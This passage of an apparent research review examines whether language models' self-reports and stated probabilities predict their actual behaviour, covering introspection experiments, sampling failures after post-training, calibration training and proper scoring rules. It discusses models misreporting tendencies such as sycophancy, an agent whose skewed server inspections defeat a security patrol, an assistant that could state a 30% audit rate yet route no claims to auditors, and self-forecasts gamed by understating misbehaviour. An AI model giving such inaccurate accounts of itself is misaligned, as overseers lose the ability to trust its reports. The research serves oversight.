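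A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of nearly identical models about as well as they matched its own. On grammar, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood the task. In a second experiment, the models chose which of two words better continues a text. The result was the same even when the text was a random string of words, which has no correct continuation that could lead all the models to agree.

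This is weaker evidence about self-reports than it may seem, because the questions were about English rather than about the model. A person can know that "whom" is correct and hardly ever write it. Similarly, a model could correctly judge a sentence to be grammatical and accurately assign it a low probability. Song, Hu and Mahowald show that a model's judgments about language don't draw specially on its own probabilities, but they never asked a model how likely it was to write a sentence.

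*Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines experiments in which models seemed to read their own activations. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. The paper reports that simple classifiers trained only on the input's word embeddings did as well as the models. When the labels were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. The models had apparently been sorting sentences by meaning, which someone without access to their activations could also do.

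*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. But a different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* also adds a control to Lindsey's experiments with injected thoughts. Some prompts pushed the model towards a concept through text, with no change to its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these prompts as injections, so they may have been noticing that something was odd rather than detecting an intervention. The test could not be repeated on the Claude models that Lindsey used. The paper also requires that a model represent its own states as states, which is more than is needed for a forecast. A number that reliably tracked the model's behaviour would be useful however the model arrived at it.

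*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) distinguishes between a model having information and reporting it. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked each whether its computation had changed. The models' reports distinguished altered from unaltered runs about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet a simple classifier that read the same activations detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, and a model fine-tuned for the task was almost perfect.

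Qwen2.5-7B's output carried some of the signal. Its yes-or-no answer never varied, but its confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. These are small models, and an alteration to activations is not a behavioural tendency. Still, the result fits the explanation from training quite well, because the information was already in the models and a little targeted training connected it to their words, which ordinary training had not done.

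### Training a model on its own record

If the link is missing, developers could try to create it through training. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to state how often they would answer "yes" to various families of questions, using their measured rates. They then tested the models on new families, where each had to predict how much more readily it endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means saying "yes" rather than "no". This tendency differs a good deal between models. The correlation between a model's forecasts and its own behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B.

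Fine-tuning also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. Suppose training a model to state the rate $s$ changes its actual rate to $g(s)=0.10+0.5s$. If the model gives in at a rate of 0.30 and learns to state 0.30, its rate becomes 0.25. A second round teaches it to state 0.25, which lowers its rate to 0.225. The stated and actual rates agree only at 0.20, which is called a fixed point because $g(0.20)=0.20$. Repeated rounds approach the fixed point in this example, but with a different $g$ the rate might never settle.

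In the experiment, the quantity shifted by an average of 0.05 for Gemma and 0.27 for Llama. After one round, Qwen2.5 72B's forecasts correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85), while Llama's correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old (0.74). Llama's result doesn't fit well with Blandfort and Pawar's comment that the tuned Llama partly describes the model it was before tuning. Training on an old record evidently doesn't always produce an outdated self-report.

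A more serious problem is that the skill did not transfer. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training on single responses. Llama's accuracy at predicting such responses rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on the evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model already computes its response to a prompt while reading it, so training only has to connect the result to an answer. On their account, no single computation contains a rate over many situations, so training can only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number. This is plausible, but they did not look inside the models to test it.

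*Would this change your answer?* found a similar limit with a much larger model. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-397B on experiments about its own behaviour, then asked it whether particular edits to a prompt would change what it did. Its predictions improved substantially, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcript and had no access to Qwen's internals. Such predictions can be useful, but a capable outside model could make them about as well.

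Models may find it even harder to predict what training will do to them. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would make them significantly more prone to failures such as deception or sycophancy. Their forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, while guessing would score about 0.5. About 22% of the 426 test cases were positive, so the standard error is roughly 0.034 even if the cases are all independent. The score is therefore about one and a half standard errors below 0.5, and the models may have been guessing.

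The task was hard for outsiders too. The best frontier model prompted directly reached 0.653, while a statistical model that used an AI auditor's reading of the dataset reached 0.801. Chen and colleagues caution that the five models were weaker than the other forecasters, so their low score may reflect general forecasting ability rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Each model was also asked about a future version of itself, so even perfect knowledge of its present tendencies might not have helped much.

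### Stronger and newer models

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign that self-knowledge improves with scale. On four evaluations with short exchanges, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which doesn't rule out a real improvement. Across all twelve entries, models that did better on exam questions tended to give better self-reports (correlation 0.48), but with so few entries this could be due to chance ($p\approx0.12$). When frontier models forecast better with reasoning on, they also improved on the generic question, which suggests they had become better at predicting AI assistants in general.

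In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check on more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They recorded how agents handled 86 everyday tasks and classified their behaviour on 23 habits, such as when they ask the user questions and whether they state their assumptions. Then they asked 14 of the models to pick the option that best described their typical behaviour for each habit. The choices matched the models' most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra described 16 of the 23 habits correctly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 described 8 correctly.

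Random guessing is too easy a standard here because the models' habits were similar. The average total variation distance between two models was only about 0.20, so a description of a typical assistant would also have beaten 33.3%. Song and colleagues did not ask the models about assistants in general, so their result is compatible with both generic knowledge and some self-knowledge. It does show that the errors don't come only from denying misconduct, because most of these habits are harmless and the models still got about half of them wrong. Neither study includes today's strongest models.

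### What a generic description cannot explain

Some of the positive results still hold. Binder et al. and Naphade et al. found that models predicted their own behavior better than other models did, mostly for the response to a single prompt. Blandfort and Pawar tested rates over many situations, so both findings could be correct.

Two other studies are harder to reconcile with the view that self-descriptions are purely generic, because a generic description would be the same for every model. Vaugrante and colleagues found that self-ratings rose and fell with measured harmfulness across 15 fine-tuned models. Plunkett and colleagues instilled randomly chosen preferences, such as how much weight a model's version of Macbeth puts on ceiling height. The models reported these preferences with moderate accuracy, though they could not have inferred them from general knowledge about AI assistants.

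In both studies, the researchers had just trained the tendency into the model with a narrow set of examples, which may also have taught it a matching description. A tendency to give in to objections usually arises instead as a side effect of rewards for many unrelated responses. Those rewards contain no compact pattern for the model to describe, and Blandfort and Pawar found almost nothing specific to the model in its descriptions of such tendencies.

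## Why models state one distribution and act on another

The counting transformer of Theorem 4.1 samples from its own estimate, so it can't hold one estimate and act on another the way chat assistants can. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, researchers at the South Korean university KAIST told GPT-4o in 200 separate calls to pick A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. GPT-4o picked A every time, though it described the distribution correctly when asked.

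The instruction did affect GPT-4o's choice, since swapping the two probabilities made it pick B 200 times. Another prompt called for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o picked 1 every time, which respected the exclusions but not the even split. It apparently uses a distribution to infer which single answer the user wants.

Over five tasks of this kind, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for GPT-4o's picks and 0.03 for its descriptions, whether it wrote down probabilities or a list of 20 example outcomes. GPT-4o does not seem to have sampled the lists at random, since it put the examples in nearly the same order each time, and when the researchers asked for a list of only one, its answers again failed to match the target.

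Seven other prompts left the average error at 0.43 or more. In one, the researchers told GPT-4o how often it had given each answer in earlier runs and asked it to produce the target distribution, which lowered the error only to 0.47. In another, they put 20 example outcomes in the target proportions before the request, and the error was 0.50. On the 70/30 task, the error with examples was 0.30, the same as picking A every time. A counting transformer with 14 A's and 6 B's in its context would pick A about 70% of the time.

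The researchers also told GPT-4o to make up a random number between 0 and 1 and to choose A if the number was below 0.70. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly in every run of the 70/30 task, but its numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A.

### Random numbers from outside

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in Google's Gemini models and the open Qwen3 models. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked the models for single draws from simple distributions, such as the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability or a bell curve. They then used goodness-of-fit tests to calculate the probability that a perfect sampler would stray at least as far from the target by chance. This probability was below $10^{-41}$ for all four models and three distributions they report.

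Such numbers show that a bias exists but don't measure its size, because with about a thousand draws even a moderate bias gives a tiny probability. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) used similar tests on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 15 distributions and 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

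The failures mostly disappeared when Gu and colleagues put a random number in the prompt. For example, they gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked it to choose one of seven colours. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and correctly chose the fifth colour. Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters passed the tests for both uniform digits and the bell curve this way. The bias came back when models had to invent the starting number themselves.

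Putting all the earlier draws in the prompt also helped with uniform distributions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro then tended to avoid values it had just produced. A transformer that estimates probabilities by counting does almost the opposite, because it produces a value more often the more often that value has appeared.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, found that models can be better at recognising a biased coin's flips than at producing them. Llama-3.1-70B could usually tell whether 100 flips came from a coin with a given bias. When it produced the flips itself, the share of ones was off by about 0.25 on average with one wording of the request and 0.12 with the best wording. Longer reasoning did not reliably help any of the models they tried it on. Having a program propose each flip and asking the model only whether to accept it reduced Llama's error from 0.20 to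 0.06, averaged over four wordings.

The program that runs a language model draws a random token at every step, so the model has a source of randomness. But as the KAIST researchers point out, the output probabilities are so concentrated that the draw almost always gives the same result. The models' probabilities were not this concentrated at first.

### What post-training changes

The KAIST researchers ran five sampling tasks on three pairs of models, each consisting of a pretrained model and the assistant that its developer made from it. The average distances from the target were:

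| Model | Pretrained only | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The pretrained models weren't good samplers either, and all three did badly on both tasks with unequal probabilities over five options. Post-training also didn't make sampling worse in every case, since it reduced Llama's error on the 70/30 task from 0.15 to 0.02.

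Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern in the output probabilities for a uniform random digit. The pretrained OLMo3-7B gave no digit more than 14% probability, while the version trained to reason gave 69% to the digit 3. The total variation distance from an even split was 0.11 for the pretrained model and 0.65 for the reasoning model.

The developer of OLMo-2 released a copy of the model after every stage of post-training, so we can see where the error grows. The average error was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after fine-tuning on example replies, 0.411 after training on preferred replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Further training alone doesn't seem to cause the increase. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining on trillions of tokens without instructions, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than that of the model it started from.

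One comparison comes closer to an experiment on the cause. The researchers subtracted the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ from the tuned weights to get the update $\tau$, then ran models with the weights

$$\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\tau$$

for several values of $\alpha$, using the same prompts each time. For Qwen2.5 the error was 0.198 with none of the update ($\alpha=0$), 0.459 with all of it ($\alpha=1$) and 0.519 when they overshot it by a quarter ($\alpha=1.25$). The average probability of the favourite answer rose from 0.59 to 0.85 and then 0.95. OLMo-2's first stage gave a similar but smaller rise. This is good evidence that the tuning update itself causes the concentration, at least in models with 7 billion parameters. It doesn't show which ingredient of post-training is responsible, because each OLMo-2 stage builds on the one before.

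Larger and newer assistants have the problem too. On the same five tasks, the average error was 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.29 for GPT-5.4, but neither model's descriptions were ever off by more than 0.05. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. GPT-5.4's results suggest that the collapse isn't inevitable. These aren't today's strongest models.

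### Rewarding one answer at a time

Models state one distribution and act on another partly because rewarding correct answers favours always giving the most common one. With the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model gets the most reward by always guessing heads. Likewise, if a model can't tell a set of problems apart, and the correct answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest, it gets the most reward by always answering A.

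If the model gives each answer $a$ with probability $q(a)$ and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, its expected reward on a problem with the correct answer $a^*$ is $q(a^*)$. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits this reward into two parts:

$$q(a^*)=\Big[q(a^*)-\tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2\Big]+\tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2.$$

The part in brackets is half the Brier score, a measure of how well the probabilities predict the correct answer, and on average it is highest when they match the true proportions. The other part is half the probability that two samples agree with each other. It doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it rewards concentration on anything, including a mistake. Averaged over the 70/30 problems, the values are:

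| Probability of A | Expected reward | Prediction part | Agreement part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Moving all the probability to A makes the prediction worse by 0.09 but raises agreement by 0.21, so training on the total favours it.

Fan measured the effect with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. After 150 training steps on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on single samples at temperature 1 rose from 38.8% to 51.4%. But the accuracy of majority votes over 16 samples, drawn at a lower temperature, fell slightly from 68.0% to 66.8%, so the model had become more consistent without its most frequent answer becoming more likely to be right.

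Rewards can't be the only cause. OLMo-2's error had already risen after fine-tuning on example replies, which uses no rewards, and public descriptions of the Mistral model mention no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Perhaps the examples have the same effect, since they usually show one good reply to each request and few requests call for a random answer. The KAIST researchers did not test this.

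### Why temperature cannot restore the distribution

Raising the temperature spreads probability out, so it looks like an obvious remedy. At temperature $T$, the ratio between the probabilities of A and B is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=e^{(z_A-z_B)/T},$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the scores that the network gives the two tokens. On the 70/30 task, the KAIST researchers found a difference of 14.75 in GPT-4o's scores, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at $T=1$. Without the instruction to split the answers 70/30, the difference was only 6.50, so asking for more B's had made B far less likely.

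To get a ratio of 70 to 30, the temperature would have to be $14.75/\ln(7/3)$, or about 17.4. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which would give B a probability of 0.06%. A temperature of 17.4 would also make the model write nonsense. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 other tokens with scores 25 below A's. At $T=1$ they hardly ever appear, but at $T=17.4$ they would together be about 24,000 times as likely as A. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10, but their models still failed the tests and wrote a readable number less often as the temperature rose.

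Sometimes no temperature can make a model sample from the distribution it was given. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Temperature never changes which of two tokens is more likely, so heads would stay above one half at every setting. Across 100 distributions, using the known target to choose the best temperature for each one removed only 19% of the error.

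### A description of a target is not a forecast

These experiments are weaker evidence about self-reports than they first seem. In most of them, the prompt contains the distribution, so a model can describe it by reading it back. The KAIST researchers also used survey questions for which GPT-4o had to supply the distribution itself, but it was estimating how Americans had answered, not describing itself. Its estimates were off by 0.22 on average, while the answers it gave when playing 100 different respondents were off by 0.46.

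As with the biased coin, a question about the target and a question about the model's own picks have different right answers. The researchers asked only about the target, so GPT-4o's accurate descriptions of it don't show that the model would misreport its own behaviour. If asked about its own picks, it might have correctly predicted that it would pick A every time.

People are likely to confuse the two anyway, because an assistant that explains a random policy sounds as if it is announcing what it will do. Hu and colleagues warn that the gap undermines any system that uses a model's stated probabilities as a stand-in for its sampling behaviour. An example from Gu and colleagues shows how costly the confusion could be. They told Gemini models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers on each request, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't predict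 it. If $p_i$ is the share of inspections that server $i$ gets, an attacker who has watched the agent will attack the server it inspects least, and will succeed with probability

$$1-\min_i p_i.$$

In 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to inspect server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never inspected the other two. The attacker's success rate was 99.9%. An operator who took "25% each" as a forecast would have expected the attacker to succeed 75% of the time. The total variation distance between that forecast and the agent's behaviour is 0.50.

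When a model always produces the most likely outcome, its stated distribution overstates how often the other outcomes occur. The danger depends on what those outcomes are. If a company tells an assistant to send a random 30% of expense claims to a human auditor, the assistant may repeat the figure accurately and never send any. If the less likely outcome is a mistake, the stated distribution makes the assistant look more error-prone than it is.

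### Training the sampler to match the statement

One solution is to leave the model unchanged, have it write down the probabilities, and use an ordinary program to draw from them. The KAIST researchers did this in one of their tests, with errors below 0.05 on every task. The model's choices then follow the distribution it stated, as they do in the counting transformer. This would work for the security patrol, but it only works if someone can list the options in advance and hand the choice to a program. Nobody can do that when the choice is whether the model gives in during a conversation.

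Arabi and colleagues instead trained the model's own probabilities to match the target. Whether a model samples correctly can only be judged from many samples together, but GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward. If all the samples in a group share one score, this leaves each with zero and the model learns nothing, so each sample needs its own reward.

They derived one from the squared distance between the model's probabilities $\pi(x)$ and the target probabilities $q(x)$:

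$$D=\sum_x\big(\pi(x)-q(x)\big)^2.$$

A small increase in $\pi(x)$ changes $D$ by $2(\pi(x)-q(x))$ times that increase. To shrink $D$, training should therefore push each $\pi(x)$ up with strength $2(q(x)-\pi(x))$, and down where this is negative. In reinforcement learning, a reward of $r(x)$ for every sample with outcome $x$ moves the model's parameters, on average, in the direction

$$\sum_x r(x)\,\nabla\pi(x).$$

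Setting $r(x)=2(q(x)-\pi(x))$ makes this exactly the direction in which $D$ falls fastest. The training program doesn't know $\pi(x)$, but it can estimate it by counting. For sample $i$ with outcome $x_i$, let $\hat p$ be the share of the *other* samples in the group that have the same outcome. The reward is then

$$r_i=2\,\big(q(x_i)-\hat p\big).$$

Take the 70/30 target and a group of ten samples, nine of them A and one B:

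| Outcome | Target $q$ | Share of the other nine, $\hat p$ | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (nine samples) | 0.70 | 8/9 | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| B (one sample) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Training makes B more likely and A slightly less likely. If all ten samples were A, each would get a reward of −0.60, and subtracting the average would leave zero for all of them. The method therefore can't make an outcome more likely if it never appears in the samples. At GPT-4o's output probabilities for the 70/30 task, B would appear about once in 2.5 million samples, so almost every group of 64, the size Arabi and colleagues used, would contain only A and teach the model nothing. Their small model was biased but still fairly random, which made it much easier to correct.

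They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 distributions from five families, such as biased coins and Poisson distributions. Training took about an hour on one graphics processor. They compared this with supervised training, which taught the model the target probabilities directly using cross-entropy loss. The errors below are median total variation distances, minus the distance expected by chance from a perfect sampler. The first two rows exclude one family with very long tails.

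| Test | Untrained | Supervised | Reward $2(q-\hat p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions used in training | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU exam questions correct | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Instructions followed (IFEval) | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

The reward removed 79% of the error on distributions the model had trained on but only 36% on five new families, and it did not help at all on one of those five. For a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still eight times too high. Supervised training produced better samples within familiar families but badly damaged the model's general ability. Some of that damage may have come from using a higher learning rate and no penalty for straying from the original model.

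In a second round of training, the prompts described urns of coloured balls or the opinions of people in different countries. The reward cut the error on new prompts of these kinds by 80% to 92%, while the MMLU score fell by 2.1 points. It cut the error by 56% to 69% when the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to work them out, for example from the balls in the urn. This is the closest result on deployed assistants to what the counting transformer does.

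### When changing the behaviour makes the words true

Despite its title, *Sample What You Say* takes the $q$ in its reward from the prompt, not from anything the model writes. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could usually name the right distribution and its parameters, but when Arabi and colleagues had it list outcomes with their probabilities, the lists were as wrong as its samples. Training it to match its own lists would have taught it to sample with the wrong probabilities.

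A developer could still set $q$ to a model's own statement. If a model states that it gives in to pushback 10% of the time but does so 35% of the time, the developer could train it on disputes with 0.10 as the target until the statement was faithful. The same training would work equally well with a statement of 60%, so its success wouldn't show that the model had any information about its own behavior. The statement would become accurate because the behavior had changed to match it, but it would be just as useful to someone relying on it as a good prediction.

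A model's stated probability is useful only if it matches the model's behaviour where people rely on it. One test is to change the stated number and see whether the behaviour changes to match in a new conversation that doesn't contain the statement. The trained model did adjust to new parameters, but the prompt nearly always contained either the target or the facts that determine it. A user who disputes an answer doesn't mention a target of 10%. In the sycophancy test by Kocielnik and colleagues, the match between self-report and behaviour disappeared once the two were in separate conversations, so a model that follows distributions in its prompt might not keep to a figure it gave elsewhere. To make it do so, the developer would have to train on disputes or put the figure in every prompt.

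Training a model to act on the distribution it states is clearly right when that distribution is a policy someone chose, as with the security patrol or the random audits. It can be harmful when the statement is just a mistaken forecast. If a model says it refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time but actually refuses it 99% of the time, training it to match its statement would make it comply five times as often. The developer should correct the stated number instead.

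## Whether scoring rules can make a self-report honest

One way to correct a model's stated probabilities is to reward accurate ones. People have elicited probabilities from human experts this way for decades, using payments designed so that forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting their true estimates. If this works for a language model, nobody needs to read the model's internal estimate, because the model does best by reporting it.

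### Which payments favour honesty

Some natural payments fail. Suppose a model estimates that it will give in to pushback with probability 0.35. After the exchange, the developer charges it the difference between its report $r$ and the outcome, which is 1 if it gave in and 0 if it held firm. The expected charge is

$$0.35(1-r)+0.65r=0.35+0.30r,$$

which is smallest at $r=0$. The model does best by saying that it never gives in.

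Squaring the difference solves the problem. The squared difference is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published it in a weather journal in 1950. If the model's estimate is $p$, its expected charge for reporting $r$ is

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=r^2-2pr+p$$
$$=(r-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only at $r=p$, so only the honest report minimizes the average penalty. In the example, the average penalty is 0.29 for a report of 0.10 and 0.2275 for a report of 0.35.

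Let $S(r,p)$ be the expected score for reporting $r$ when the forecaster's estimate is $p$. The rule is proper if $S(p,p)\ge S(r,p)$ for every $r$, and strictly proper if only $r=p$ reaches the maximum. Another strictly proper rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*). Language models therefore already train on a proper scoring rule, but pretraining applies it to their predictions of the next token, not to the accuracy of a rate they state. To reward honest reports, a developer has to apply the rule to the stated number.

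A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its actual estimate, but it can't improve the model's information about itself. If a model can't detect that it gives in more often on law questions than on arithmetic, its best report for either is its average rate across both.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence in answers

Most work on training models with scoring rules concerns confidence in answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on exam-style questions gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier score from this reward. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

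$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$ honestly, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone would not ensure that, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would incur no penalty, while an honest report of 60% would incur an expected penalty of 0.24. The log score has this problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. An honest report on an answer with an even chance of being right would earn an average of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

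Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy. For comparison, they also trained a classifier from the same base model to judge whether another model's solutions were right.

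| Training set and method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
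| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward mattered more than the written analysis, since asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

But much of the improvement could have come from lower confidence on every question. On HotpotQA, the average Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that was right 62% of the time and always gave 62% as its confidence would have scored about 0.235. The classifier's results also suggest that good calibration doesn't require privileged access. On mathematics, the classifier was better than RLCR at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

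Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. After the model answers, their method looks at its probability $q_i$ of writing each percentage $i$ from 0 to 100 as its confidence. The loss is the expected Brier score over those percentages,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(c-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

Li and colleagues prove that this loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. Concentrating on one output is desirable here because the model expresses its uncertainty through the percentage itself, though it would be a failure when a model should be sampling from a distribution.

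The method needed only 2,000 training questions, with one answer to each. Averaged over five question sets, it reduced calibration error from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model and from 0.439 to 0.188 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. Even on HotpotQA, where the training questions came from, Qwen's error was still 0.42, compared with 0.04 for Llama. The theorem describes the best possible outcome of training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it also depends on the data, the architecture and the optimisation. A model trained with a proper scoring rule can evidently be better calibrated about another model's answers than that model is. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers, its ratings had a calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers.

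A confidence in a single answer leaves the rest of the distribution unstated. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to several answers at once. For example, the model might list tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30, and the reward subtracts the average Brier score of the three confidences. On medical diagnosis, the model's estimate of the chance that at least one of its three diagnoses was right had a calibration error of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give three answers without the calibration reward.

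The extension worked less well on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 when RLCR trained the model to give one answer. The model tended to make its confidences add up to one, although the right answer was among its three less than 30% of the time. Honest confidences would have left most of the probability unassigned, but the model did not learn to do this in training. A tendency from earlier training can therefore persist even when the scoring rule is proper.

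### From right answers to future actions

All these methods score correctness. A model that gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40 might still name it first in every run, so the confidences in its list don't predict its behaviour. To score a self-report, the developer has to ask the model how likely it is to give in, run the exchange, classify the response and penalise the report by $(r-y)^2$, where $r$ is the reported probability and $y$ is 1 if the model gave in and 0 otherwise. One run per report is enough to make honesty optimal on average, so the developer doesn't need to measure the true rate first. But each training example requires a realistic situation, a complete run and a judgment about what happened, whereas an answer key can be reused indefinitely.

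The Brier score barely penalises a model for denying rare behaviours. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, reporting a probability of zero instead of the true probability raises its average penalty by only 0.000001. The log score is more suitable for such cases because the penalty is infinite the first time the model misbehaves after reporting zero. The log score does not conflict with the reward for correct answers when the developer rewards only the forecast.

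The timing also differs. In RLCR and ConfTuner, the model states its confidence after it has answered, whereas a model that forecasts its own behaviour is predicting an action it will itself take later.

Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, studied this problem in people. In their example, a company pays workers to photograph places and wants each worker to predict when she will take a photo. They prove that strictly proper scoring rules, and only those, lead workers to declare their predictions truthfully, if workers can find the declaration that maximises their expected gain. The declarations are self-fulfilling, meaning that a worker who then does what is best for her will act with the probabilities she declared if she was right about outside events.

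The payment rewards honest forecasts, but it also affects how the worker wants to act. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast of an action with probability $p$ has an expected penalty of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an action with an even chance and zero for one that is certain. If the worker hardly cares when she takes the photo, she can earn more by picking a time and sticking to it. If a developer rewarded a model's forecasts and actions with the same score, the model would similarly gain from always giving in or never giving in, and would score equally well either way. The developer can reduce this pressure by rewarding only the forecast, but forecasts and actions come from the same weights, so training on reports can still shift the behaviour.

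### When the report changes the act

Even if only the forecast earns a reward, the model may read its forecast before it acts and respond to it. Models apparently responded to their own answers this way in Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy test. Forecasts that influence their outcomes are called performative.

Let $f(r)$ be the model's true chance of giving in after it has reported $r$. A report is a fixed point if $f(r)=r$, so that it is still correct after the model has made it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty. If $f$ is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. If the model always did whatever it had just reported as less likely, there would be no fixed point, and no report could be correct.

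Suppose that the model's chance of giving in is $f(r)=0.3+0.25r$. The fixed point is 0.40, since $0.3+0.25\times0.40=0.40$. But the expected Brier score, which the model wants to keep low, is

$$f(r)(1-r)^2+(1-f(r))r^2=0.3-0.35r+0.5r^2,$$

and this is smallest at $r=0.35$. After that report, the true chance is 0.3875. The model has understated its chance of giving in by 0.0375, and it scores better than it would with the honest 0.40.

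If the report has more influence, the distortion can be much larger. With $f(r)=0.2+0.5r$, the fixed point is again 0.40, but the expected score is $0.2+0.1r$. Lower scores are better, so the best report is 0.

| Chance of giving in after report $r$ | Fixed point | Best-scoring report | True chance after that report | Expected Brier score: fixed point | Expected Brier score: best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
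| $0.3+0.25r$ | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.3875 | 0.24 | 0.23875 |
| $0.2+0.5r$ | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

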